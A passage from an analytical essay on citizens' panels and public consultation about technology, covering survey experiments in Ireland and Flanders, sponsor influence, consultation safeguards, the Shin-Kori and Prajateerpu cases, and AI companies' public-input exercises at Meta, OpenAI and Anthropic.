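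In Flanders, 3,102 people read a fictional newspaper article about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, a government-convened panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In the other two versions, the government decided without a panel, either after internal discussion alone or after consulting experts and interest groups. Unlike the Irish respondents, the Flemish respondents might or might not get the measures they preferred.

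The Irish answers were on a scale from 0 to 10 and the Flemish ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the change compared with a decision made without a panel, as a percentage of each scale's length. For Flanders, the comparison is with internal discussion alone.

| | Advice followed | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: the process was fair | +9.6 | +4.5 |
| Ireland: willing to accept the decision | +5.8 | +1.4 (could be chance) |
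| Flanders: the process was fair | +10.7 | −10.7 |
| Flanders: willing to accept the decision | +7.5 | −8.8 |

In both places, a panel made the decision more acceptable when the government followed its advice. The Irish figure comes entirely from people who had just lost. They accepted an unwelcome decision more readily when a group of ordinary citizens had recommended it.

The Flemish results favour the sceptics in cases where the government ignored the panel. Respondents thought the process less fair, were less willing to accept the decision and trusted the government slightly less than when there was no panel. The Irish results give critics a little support, because even an ignored assembly made the process seem fairer. But it did not make people noticeably more willing to accept the decision, which is what a sponsor would be trying to achieve.

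Even the gain in fairness is less certain than it looks, because it averages cases in which parliament overrode the assembly with cases in which voters did so in a referendum. When parliament overrode the assembly, which is closer to what a ministry does, the gain was only 0.31 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval about −0.16 to 0.78). That gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the parliament and referendum cases.

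The results may differ partly because the comparison groups received different information. Before the Irish respondents learned how the decision was made, the researchers told all of them that it could go to a citizens' assembly first. Those in the group without a panel therefore knew that the government could have asked citizens and had not, which may have made deciding without a panel look worse and the ignored assembly look better by comparison. The Flemish comparison groups read nothing about panels.

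Experience may also have lowered Irish expectations. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and Irish governments had acted on some assemblies' proposals but not others. Flanders had held few panels, so respondents there may have taken the invitation as a promise to listen. That would fit Hildreth's finding about raised hopes, but neither experiment measured respondents' expectations.

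Governments most often adopt part of a panel's advice, as they did in Brussels and in most of the Spanish cases. In Flanders, partial adoption also seemed to do slightly worse than holding no panel, by 0.15 to 0.32 points on the seven-point scale. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory and leave open whether a good explanation would have softened the reaction. It might have, because Bies found in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a decision maker's justification affects how fair people think a decision was, whether or not they had a say.

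In the Irish experiment, a referendum increased perceived fairness and acceptance more than any panel did. It raised fairness by about 1.5 points out of 10 and acceptance by almost 1.2, while an assembly whose advice was followed raised them by about 1.0 and 0.6. A government that wanted acceptance above all would do better to let everyone vote, but voters might then decide against it.

### Where the incentive to interfere lies

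These results suggest that a sponsor that has already decided gains little by holding an honest panel and ignoring its advice. It gains more if the panel recommends what the sponsor already planned to do, because readers cannot tell whether the government took the panel's advice or had already decided.

Suppose a ministry will approve a technology whatever its panel says, and the Flemish figures for acceptance apply. If the panel agrees with the ministry, acceptance rises by 0.45 points on the seven-point scale, and if it disagrees, acceptance falls by 0.53. With even odds of agreement, acceptance falls by 0.04 points on average. The average change is zero when the chance of agreement is about 54%. If a loaded question or slanted briefing raises that chance to 90%, acceptance rises by 0.35 points on average.

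The Irish figures are more favorable to the ministry, since ignoring an assembly did no measurable harm, but here too the ministry did better when the assembly agreed with it. A panel that is free to say no but has no influence on the decision is a poor way to engineer consent, so critics have reason to look hardest at the choices a sponsor makes before the panel votes.

The calculation assumes that the interference stays hidden. If people discover it, the gain may shrink. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that a panel made decisions seem more legitimate but that even minor biases in its membership mattered. It also summarizes earlier research showing, like the table, that the gains can vanish or even reverse when a panel's advice is ignored.

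### Whether the sponsor's name matters

A sponsor with a stake in a decision would have less to gain from holding a panel if people discounted panels run by interested parties, but there is little evidence on whether they do. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (2025) addresses the question most directly, in a survey experiment with 2,992 people in Finland. It uses a real citizens' jury on climate policy, commissioned by a ministry, to examine how trust in the jury responds to information about its organiser, members, competence and recommendations. But people can trust a jury and still reject the policy that follows. A closer test of the critics' charge would describe the same panel and verdict to everyone, change only who paid for the panel, and ask whether they accepted the decision.

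Indirect evidence suggests that a link to government does not put most people off. *Catching the deliberative wave* asked a representative sample of people in Germany who had not taken part in a panel to compare panel designs. They generally preferred panels that gave advice and worked with existing institutions to panels with power of their own. Citizens disaffected with politics were more open to powerful, independent panels, though mostly indifferent to them. This preference for advisory panels does not mean that a government can safely ignore their advice. The Flemish article said plainly that the panel's advice was not binding, and respondents still held the refusal against the government.

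Sponsors may gain little public trust by designing a panel well. Már and Gastil (2021) studied how voters in three American states regarded real panels. On average, voters were unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them, and details of how the panels worked did not make them seem more legitimate. One result suggested that voters trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from both sides, perhaps because the mention of partisans reminded them of politics.

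Yet the panels still influenced how people voted and taught them more than the usual voter pamphlet did, largely regardless of whether they trusted the panel. A panel can therefore change minds by supplying information, even among people who do not see it as a legitimate authority. This gives critics more reason to worry about briefing materials, because an error in them could reach the public through the panel's report and mislead even people who distrust the panel.

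### Taking part, and being organised against it

People who take part have far more to judge by than people who read a short article. Germann and colleagues cite evidence that deliberative events can make participants feel that others take their views seriously, which raises their trust in politics. But people can enjoy an event without accepting what the sponsor does next. Participants in the American forum on human enhancement mostly wanted to take part in such an exercise again, though they had less faith in its political effect afterwards than before.

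A small experiment shows that a process can make people more accepting of decisions they oppose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked 181 online workers about a minimum wage of $30 an hour and two disputes over hiring. Some spoke to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them, and the researchers varied the interview and the display separately. People who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and other participants as more worthy of respect, even though all of them were given decisions that went against their stated preferences.

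This could help an honest organiser whose participants are bound to disagree. But the benefit came from hearing fellow citizens, which a sponsor could arrange without letting any of them affect the decision. The display did not consistently make people more willing to engage with those they disagreed with, and it sometimes drew attention to their divisions.

The experiments provide the least evidence about organised opponents, the people a sponsor most needs to worry about. The nearest evidence comes from Northern Ireland, where *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens assemblies in deeply divided places* (2021) found that the public supported letting a citizens' assembly settle major disputes, even when they disagreed with its decision. Support was lower among people with strong ideological views. In the Irish experiment, by contrast, a panel affected people with strong and weak opinions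 about equally. Both findings can be true, because people with strong views may start out less favourable to a panel and still react to it as much as anyone else.

The Irish effects came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. This is encouraging for a sponsor that follows its panel's advice, and it counts against critics who might expect distrustful people to be the hardest to win over. But a group that has fought a technology for years may react differently from people who distrust politicians in general.

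Campaign groups that are dissatisfied with a consultation can challenge it in court or disrupt it. Greenpeace sued the British government over a poor consultation on nuclear power and won, and activists in France made the national debate on nanotechnology nearly impossible to hold. Campaign groups can also affect how other people react. Folger's frustration effect appeared when people learned that somebody else thought the outcome unfair, and much of a campaign group's work is telling people that an outcome is unfair. A sponsor that ignores its panel may therefore face more resentment when campaigners are active in the dispute than when nobody else is following it.

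### How far the experiments are from a real dispute

The decisions that respondents in Ireland and Flanders read about were imaginary, so no one stood to gain or lose by them. Respondents rated their willingness to accept the decision minutes later, on a screen. The Flemish researchers measured reactions to a choice that a later government could change, between transport measures such as cycle lanes and railways. People may react quite differently to a nuclear power station near their homes, or to a crop they believe could spread.

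The samples were also unrepresentative. The Flemish respondents had volunteered for a university's survey panel and were more often male, older, better educated and interested in politics than the general population. The Irish sample had too few people with little education or little interest in politics. Random assignment makes the comparisons within each sample fair, but people who rarely follow politics might care less about how a government treats a panel.

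Both experiments also told respondents about the panel and what became of its advice. In a real dispute, many people never hear that a panel met, so it can't affect how they feel about the decision. The decision may also come much later. Almost eight months passed between the end of GM Nation?'s public meetings and the announcement on GM crops. By then some people will have forgotten the debate, and others will have heard what became of it only from a minister who says he listened or a campaigner who says he did not.

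## Safeguards, and cases in which the sponsor lost

If sponsors have an incentive to interfere through the choices they make before a panel votes, the natural protection is to take those choices away from them. Governments and organisers have tried several ways of doing this, and each has weaknesses.

### An organiser the sponsor does not hire

Denmark went furthest in protecting panels from sponsors. In 1995 Parliament made the Danish Board of Technology, whose consensus conferences other countries copied, permanent by law. The Board had an annual grant and its own governors, and it picked many of its own subjects, so a ministry could not choose who ran a panel and had little say over when the panel met or what it discussed. No single department paid for the Board's work, so the Board also didn't have a contractor's incentive to please a client in the hope of getting the next job.

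The Board depended on Parliament instead. In late 2011 a new government dropped the Board's grant from its budget, and the law behind the Board was repealed. The staff carried on from 2012 as a private non-profit foundation, which has to earn much of its income from projects. The US Congress had similarly closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding. There is no sign that the Danish government was punishing the Board for a verdict, but a body that can be closed by a budget cut has a reason to avoid annoying the people who write the budget.

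A formally independent process can also leave the most important choice to the sponsor. In the French nanotechnology debate, an independent commission ran the meetings, but the ministries wrote the dossier.

*Reflexively engaging with technologies of participation* (Voß 2015) raises a different objection. After critics accused British panels of whitewashing government policy, organisers responded with professional associations, quality criteria and standard methods. Voß warns that this creates a new technocracy, in which experts in participation decide who counts as the public and how it should behave. Even when an independent organiser takes over the design from the sponsor, the participants still do not control it.

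### Several funders and a balanced board

Mixed funding makes it harder for one body to threaten a project by withdrawing its money. A project with four equal funders can probably survive losing one, but if one funder pays 80%, the other three offer little protection. A balanced steering board similarly divides the power to approve the organisers, the question and the briefing among members from opposing camps.

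Sharing control among several sponsors does not give participants any control. The NanoJury had mixed funding, but Singh noted that the organisers still chose the nanotechnology witnesses.

A balanced board catches only the biases its members disagree about. If the industry and its opponents both think safety is the issue, neither will object to a question about safety. An outvoted member can do little except resign, as two did from the group overseeing the 2010 dialogue on GM food. Resigning alerts outsiders to a problem but leaves the board less balanced.

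### A record of changes to the briefing

If a log records who asked for each change to a briefing, when and why, the sponsor can still suggest edits but cannot hide them. The contractor in the 2007 nuclear consultation kept no such log.

Suppose a handout goes through 60 edits, 40 of them from the ministry. Each of the 40 may be defensible, but if 30 soften a risk or strengthen a benefit, readers can see the pattern in the edit log. They cannot use the log to find options that the first draft left out. The log is of little use to participants if it comes out a year later, so organisers could publish it before the panel meets, while there is still time to correct the text.

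### Reasons for refusing advice

A duty to give reasons at the response stage means that the sponsor may refuse a recommendation but not ignore it. The Brussels parliament applies this rule to its permanent committees of citizens and politicians, where the politicians must justify any refusal.

Sponsors often fail to reply at all. The Consultation Institute's *The Week in Parliament* describes a pandemic-era consultation on Northern Ireland's budget that lasted little more than a month. Members of the assembly complained that ministers had hardly considered the answers. The institute's writer searched for a government response and could not find one, nor any mention of the answers in the draft budget.

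When a sponsor does give reasons for a decision, it may have looked for them after making up its mind, as the minister's aide in Brussels admitted doing. Stating the criteria in advance would make this harder. If a council says it will reject anything costing over £50,000, it cannot easily object later to the cost of a £40,000 proposal.

### What English courts require

Only a court can tell a ministry that it has consulted badly and must accept the finding. English judges mostly use four tests from a 1985 case, *Gunning*, about a London council's plans to reorganise its schools:

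1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them and respond intelligently.
3. It must give people adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The first principle restricts the sponsor's timing, the second and third its briefing, and the fourth its response. None of them governs who runs the process, and they restrict the question it asks only indirectly. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Haringey, another London council, which had consulted residents about cutting help with council tax. The council had presented the cut as unavoidable, although it could have raised the tax or drawn on its reserves. The judges held that people could not respond intelligently without knowing about such alternatives.

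This protection is limited. A body may have a preferred option and still be at a "formative stage", as long as it could change its mind. English law also imposes no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, a promise or an established practice, so a ministry that has made no promise may have no duty to consult. A company that asks the public about its own products is not normally subject to judicial review.

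Winning in court may not change the decision. The Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but did not order a new one. After Greenpeace won its nuclear case in 2007, ministers consulted again and confirmed the policy. If ministers had already decided, the ruling led to better information for the public but made the decision no more open to change.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

Sponsors do not always get the answer they pay for, although some critics claim they do. GM Nation? went against a government that favoured biotechnology, though ministers then largely did not follow its findings. In South Korea in 2017, the sponsor had promised voters one outcome, but the panel it paid for chose the other, and the sponsor followed the panel's decision.

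Moon Jae-in campaigned for president on a promise to phase out nuclear power. According to Jang (2017), in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*, he repeated the promise in office and said that the government would "completely scrap" plans for reactors then under way. Two of these, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were 28.8% complete. The state-run nuclear company had already spent about $1.4 billion on them, and the total loss from cancelling them was estimated at $2.3 billion. The government suspended the work in July. Critics objected to the wasted money and to the harm to builders and local residents, and Moon responded by referring the question to a public deliberation.

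The cabinet created and funded the process, but Participedia describes a design that gave many of the choices to others. Academic institutions nominated 17 candidates for the committee in charge, and nine got seats. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and found 5,981 who were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them, in proportion to sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors. GM Nation? had no such protection against one side making up most of the participants. Of the 500 selected, 471 completed the process.

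Participants received a 70-page book. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and the background, and each side wrote its own chapter of argument. The two sides' chapters appeared in reverse order in half the copies. Experts checked the figures but not the arguments, so participants had to judge for themselves any claim that contained no number. This was still a stronger safeguard than a log of changes, because the government did not edit either side's case.

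After a month of reading and online lectures, participants met for three days in October. In groups of nine or ten, they discussed each topic for an hour and agreed on one question for each side. A speaker had two minutes to answer, the opponents two minutes to rebut, and the speaker one minute to reply. Many participants said the hour was too short, especially since choosing the questions took up much of it.

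*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that the committee announced the result on 20 October. Of the 471 participants, 59.5% voted to resume building and 40.5% to stop. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* gives a margin of error of 3.6 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the majority. Moon had promised beforehand to respect the recommendation, according to Aju Daily, and he did. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he thanked the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asked his supporters to accept those choices.

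His thanks suggest that the defeat helped him, because the panel let him break an expensive promise without appearing to give in to the nuclear industry. The same survey also supported his longer-term aim, with 53.2% wanting the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run and 35.5% wanting it to continue as before. Jang expected this result to lend Moon's gradual phase-out some legitimacy, and Moon announced that the government would allow no further new reactors. This policy lasted until 2022, when his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out.

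Both camps complained about the design. Some commentators thought that stopping work before the panel met had put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors, but the panel still chose to resume construction. In The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a supporter of the phase-out called that decision "ridiculous" and, as the title indicates, blamed the question. The state had already spent heavily on the two reactors, and a panel that met before construction began might have refused them. The previous government's commitment may therefore have biased the result against the new government.

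A comparison with Japan in Matsui (2020) supports that reading. In 2012 the Japanese government used the same method to ask a panel how much nuclear power the country should use by 2030, and support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The Korean participants also leaned away from nuclear power when asked about the long run, and favored the reactors only on the narrower question. The two countries differ in other ways, the most important being that Japan had suffered the Fukushima disaster the year before its panel.

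### What a sponsor's defeat proves

Shin-Kori shows that sponsors can lose, but it does not show that any other panel was free of sponsor influence. Suppose governments hold 100 panels. Fifty are free and approve the sponsor's plan half the time, while the other 50 are tilted toward the sponsor and approve it 90% of the time.

| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 free panels | 25 | 25 |
| 50 tilted panels | 45 | 5 |

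A refusal is good evidence that the panel was free, since 25 of the 30 panels that refuse the sponsor are free. Defenders could present those 30 refusals as an impressive record of independence, but 45 of the 70 approvals come from tilted panels. A ministry whose panel approved its plan therefore cannot support that approval by citing South Korea, unless its own panel had similar protections.

The overall rate of refusal would be more informative. Sponsors would lose about 50 times if all 100 panels in the example were free, and about 10 times if all were tilted. Estimating that rate would take a fair sample of panels and a record of what each sponsor wanted beforehand. Famous defeats are a poor substitute because people remember them for being unusual.

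### Prajateerpu

Campaigners and researchers who organise panels can also have a preferred answer. Vision 2020, a development plan by the government of Andhra Pradesh in southern India, would have merged small farms, promoted GM crops and mechanisation, and cut the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. The World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) supported it. Local organisations worried about the plan approached Michel Pimbert of the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) in London. They set up a citizens' jury called Prajateerpu, "the people's verdict", with Pimbert and Tom Wakeford, who was then at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Sussex and later facilitated the NanoJury.

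*Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2003) describes the hearings of June 2001. Eighteen of the 19 jurors were poor farmers, mostly women from low castes or indigenous groups, and the other was a woman from a town. Videos presented three futures: Vision 2020, organic farming for export, and local self-reliance. Thirteen witnesses gave evidence, including a state agriculture official and a representative of Syngenta, a company that sells GM seed. Jurors spent about as long questioning the witnesses as listening to them. When the Syngenta representative linked GM crops to feeding a growing population, a farmer asked why, in that case, he himself had a surplus at home that he could not sell.

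The jurors could combine the three futures or reject them all. They opposed GM crops, contract farming and the displacement of rural people, and asked for community control over land and food.

In March 2002 a juror helped to launch the report in the British Parliament. DFID had not paid for the jury and had declined to take part, but the report criticised DFID's work. According to Wakeford and Pimbert (2004), in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge*, DFID's India office complained to both institutes of "gross misinformation". In a later online debate, critics said that the choice of jurors lacked rigour and that the videos were biased. Some, including DFID's India office, called the exercise advocacy, not research. In a reply, *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003), the head of that office denied that DFID wholly endorsed industrialised farming and said that DFID valued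 consultation.

IDS withdrew the report from sale, while IIED kept it online. *The people's vision* adds that one author was suspended and the other disciplined, until protests from unions and board members got the measures revoked. DFID provided 60% to 70% of IDS's income and about 18% of IIED's. Two institutes are too few to prove a pattern, but the case suggests that a funder can put pressure on a panel's organisers even if it didn't pay for the panel.

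The organisers tried to prevent capture by seeking money for the jury from bodies with conflicting interests, but 65% came from Dutch government aid, and a Dutch aid official sat on the five-member panel that oversaw fairness. Another 30% came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped to fund the development of rice enriched with vitamin A. The jurors rejected that rice by name, so here too the result may have gone against a funder's wishes.

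During the online debate John Gaventa, a researcher on participation, asked whether anyone would have worried about rigour if the jury had favoured the official plan. It is a fair question to put to DFID. Critics of government panels have to face the reverse question, because Prajateerpu had several features to which they object elsewhere:

| Prajateerpu | A similar feature in an official exercise |
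|---|---|
| The organisers had concerns about Vision 2020 before they began | The ministry had a "preliminary view" before the 2007 nuclear events |
| Neither the plan's backers nor industry sat on the oversight panel | No critical group attended Queensland's 2008 nanotechnology dialogue |
| Facilitators, short of time, encouraged recommendations that most jurors could accept | The 1994 British conference on GM crops allowed no minority views |

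The second comparison is more favourable to Prajateerpu than it looks, because the organisers had invited DFID and a tobacco company to join the oversight panel. The choice of jurors is harder to defend. Pimbert and Wakeford state openly in *An introduction to Prajateerpu* that the selection favoured the poor and marginalised. That is a good way to learn what poor farmers think of a plan that would move many of them off the land, but a weak basis for a "people's verdict" on the future of a whole state. Campaigners promoted the jury as a contest. The day before the hearings, GMWatch's dispatch *Indian Farmers Vs Globalised Capital* announced that farmers would put the World Bank's and DFID's plans on trial.

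In *Reflections on the e-forum on participatory processes for policy change* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2003), the organisers admit that the report twice made a claim or implied a motive without giving all their evidence. But they also argue that objectivity is the wrong test for research that aims to help people act, an argument that critics would not accept from a ministry.

At least one critic of official assessments held Prajateerpu to the same standard. Stirling, who objects to official assessments that force a single conclusion, was among the researchers who in 2007 faulted Prajateerpu for imposing a "simplistic consensus", according to Kuruganti and colleagues. The organisers answered that these critics had not attended, had not watched the video record of the entire hearings, and probably got most of their funding from DFID. The video does count in Prajateerpu's favour, since few official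 panels give outsiders so much to check. The funding argument is weaker because it assumes that researchers say what their funders want, which the organisers denied in their own case.

### Groups that nobody invited

Prajateerpu is easier to defend as an organised group speaking for itself than as a sample of the public. Wehling (2012) argues in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* that such groups can have as good a claim to be heard as any panel. He distinguishes "invited" participation, in which an institution chooses the subject and the people, from "uninvited" participation, which begins when people organise themselves. His main example of the latter is associations of patients with rare diseases, which raise money for research, collect members' experience of treatments and bring scattered scientists together.

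Wehling first argues that these groups achieve more than lay panels. Organisers of lay panels often look for people with no firm opinions and little knowledge of the subject, who are also the least likely to press for results once the panel ends. Patients' associations last for years, know their subject and have a reason to persist. They helped put rare diseases, which mainstream medicine had neglected, on the research agenda.

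Legitimacy is harder to establish, because these groups openly pursue their own interests. Wehling replies that governments and companies already steer research towards their own interests. If everyone else must set self-interest aside, the powerful can pass off their own view as the common good. In some cases the common good also consists of individual interests. Fair access to medicine, for example, means access for each group of patients.

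An obvious objection is that nobody chose these groups to speak for the public. Patients with a well-run association may win research money at the expense of others who are just as ill but less organised. Wehling discusses three further problems that the sociologist Steven Epstein identified. Leaders may not speak for their members, members who learn the science may move towards the scientists' view, and companies may co-opt a group, as drug firms have done by funding patients' associations. Wehling thinks that independent money and honest internal debate can limit these dangers, so they are objections to particular groups rather than to uninvited participation as such.

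He is right that a group need not be representative to be heard. A patients' association that says whom it speaks for misleads nobody, but a panel that claims to show what the public would think has to justify how its members were chosen. Deserving to be heard does not entitle a group to decide, however, and research funders still have to weigh its claims against those of people who have no association.

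The argument also justifies less protest than it may seem to. Most of Wehling's cases are associations that do research or press for it, though he quotes the philosopher Iris Young's remark that activists often want "to rupture a stream of thought, rather than to weave an argument". This supports the Grenoble activists' refusal to join the French nanotechnology debate and their noisy objections to it, but not preventing other people from meeting, because those people also had interests to express.

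Wehling does not want to abolish invited panels. After a 2005 consensus conference in Madison, Wisconsin, some participants formed their own nanotechnology group with researchers' help and held public "Nano Cafes". He also supports the sociologist David Hess's idea of a "dissensus conference", where leading scientists would debate publicly with colleagues whose approaches get little funding, in front of regulators, companies and campaigners. Nobody would have to write a joint report. Someone would still have to decide whom to invite, and Wehling's only answer is to make the event as inclusive as possible and accept that people will dispute the choice.

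## Public deliberation organised by AI developers

Companies that build AI systems began consulting the public about them in 2023. They have paid for online forums, surveyed people about how a chatbot should answer, and trained an experimental model on rules that ordinary Americans proposed. A developer has more control than most ministries in the earlier cases, because it makes the product, pays for the discussion and decides what to do with the advice.

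### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's first topic for public deliberation was bullying in virtual reality. In 2022 it brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. Landemore has advised OpenAI on public input and wants developers to seek much more of it.

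In October 2023, Meta held a forum on the principles that should guide how AI chatbots engage with users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, its academic partner, counts 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The lab surveys a sample of people, gives them balanced information, has them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. A year later, people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta counts 887 participants in that forum, while Landemore puts the number above 1,000.

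Meta chose when to hold the forums and used them to discuss what it calls "our innovation questions". The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that works regularly for Meta, says it "designed and delivered" one of the forums. It is therefore judging its own work when it says its continuing partnership with Meta has produced strong evidence that such forums are promising.

Meta had less control over the reporting, because Stanford researchers published the full results of the 2023 forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). But a sponsor can still choose what to emphasise. Meta had asked how chatbots should behave, but according to Social Media Today, the results it highlighted began with a finding that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Before the discussion, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought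 so, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, and Meta said that more than half did afterwards. People may have changed their minds for good reasons.

Meta says it works with teams across the company to "inform product and policy decisions" with the findings. This claim is hard to check because it would be true even if a product manager read the report and changed nothing.

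### A forum shared by six companies

In November 2025 Stanford ran a forum on AI agents for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum was to cover questions the industry was already considering.

The briefing had better safeguards than the handouts in the 2007 nuclear consultation. According to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked it for balance and accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, had also advised the forum, so it was partly checking a project it had helped to shape.

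Participants liked the idea of agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. A company could act on all of this, for example by making an agent stop for approval before every payment.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, names no product that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that they agreed with existing plans rather than influenced them. If each company had published its plans for agents before the forum, outsiders could have compared them with what it did later, as Vrydagh did in Brussels.

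Stanford planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026. It also invited industry leaders and researchers to a closed symposium in July 2026. The announcement, *Understanding AI Adoption* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), lists the "obstacles people face in adopting AI" and proposes ways to improve their "understanding and comfort". This comes close to the deficit model, though the organisers also asked for papers on accountability and the risks people perceive.

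### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme began in 2023 and funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team and promised pilots that would use the prototypes to steer its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* finds that very little has followed from such initiatives.

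The new team did carry out a substantial survey, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. Its subject was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The process had five steps:

1. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and AI models wrote four possible responses to each.
2. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked the responses, explained their choices and scored a list of criteria, to which they could add their own.
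3. An OpenAI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.
4. Where they disagreed, a researcher or another AI model proposed changes to the document.
5. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks such as mass manipulation.

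OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec. It used its own model to interpret what the document implied, so the 80% figure partly reflects that model's interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It warned that it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the document, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

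The survey is still easier to check than Meta's forums, because OpenAI published the responses and anyone can compare versions of the Model Spec. However, changing the document does not necessarily change the product. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said that its models followed the document much better than before but still had significant room for improvement.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, OpenAI released the participants' criteria in two versions (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, after AI models removed those they classified as unclear, irrelevant or unusable. The core version merges similar criteria and keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility.

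One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither request. A third participant wanted the answer to point out "patriarchal power dynamics", and the closest instruction in the core version is to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and anyone can read the rest in the full version.

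The scoring also favoured criteria that OpenAI had supplied. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could not rate criteria that other participants wrote, so each of those had only its author's rating. A supplied criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one written by a participant, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The written criteria had no chance to gain wider support, although giving more weight to criteria with more ratings is reasonable.

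### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of the values it wants them to have. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to draw up an alternative constitution with about 1,000 Americans, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents the method as a remedy for the lack of any well-defined way to bring public input into a model's training.

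Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own principles. Landemore reports that the first model was less biased in some areas. This is the best evidence of influence from any of the developers' exercises, because the comparison shows what would have happened without the public. But the evidence comes from a research model, and the effect on the product was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

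In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution and said its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but none from the public. Anthropic has since reported talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). The talks add outside views, but the participants are specialists in their traditions.

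In Anthropic's largest exercise, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears during one week in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Because Anthropic invited only its own users, the interviews left out people who refuse to use AI. The company published hopeful answers and alarming ones, including one from a support specialist who lost a job to an AI system. A passage about AI's benefits in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* draws on the same interviews but gives only happy examples, such as a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with her mother. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the company uses such research to change Claude and its products, but does not link any particular change to the interviews.

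The table shows who made the six choices that can affect the result.

| | Meta's forums | Shared forum, 2025 | OpenAI's survey | Anthropic's public constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Meta | Stanford and the companies | OpenAI | Anthropic and its partner |
| Question | Meta, with its partners | Questions the industry was considering | OpenAI, through its choice of prompts | Anthropic and its partner |
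| Organisers | Stanford and a consultancy | Stanford | OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic and its partner |
| Briefing | Meta's partners | Outside groups checked it | No briefing, only prompts and responses | Mostly other participants' proposals |
| Reporting | Stanford, with Meta's own summaries | Stanford, with companies' own summaries | OpenAI | Anthropic and its partner |
| Response | Meta | Each company | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Anthropic |

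Outsiders had the most say over the briefing and the reporting, and none over the response.

### The question nobody asked

All of these exercises asked how AI should behave or what people wanted from it, and none of their published questions was about whether a company should build or release a system. One of the shared forum's guiding questions was where users saw "the most value in AI agents", which presupposes that agents have value.

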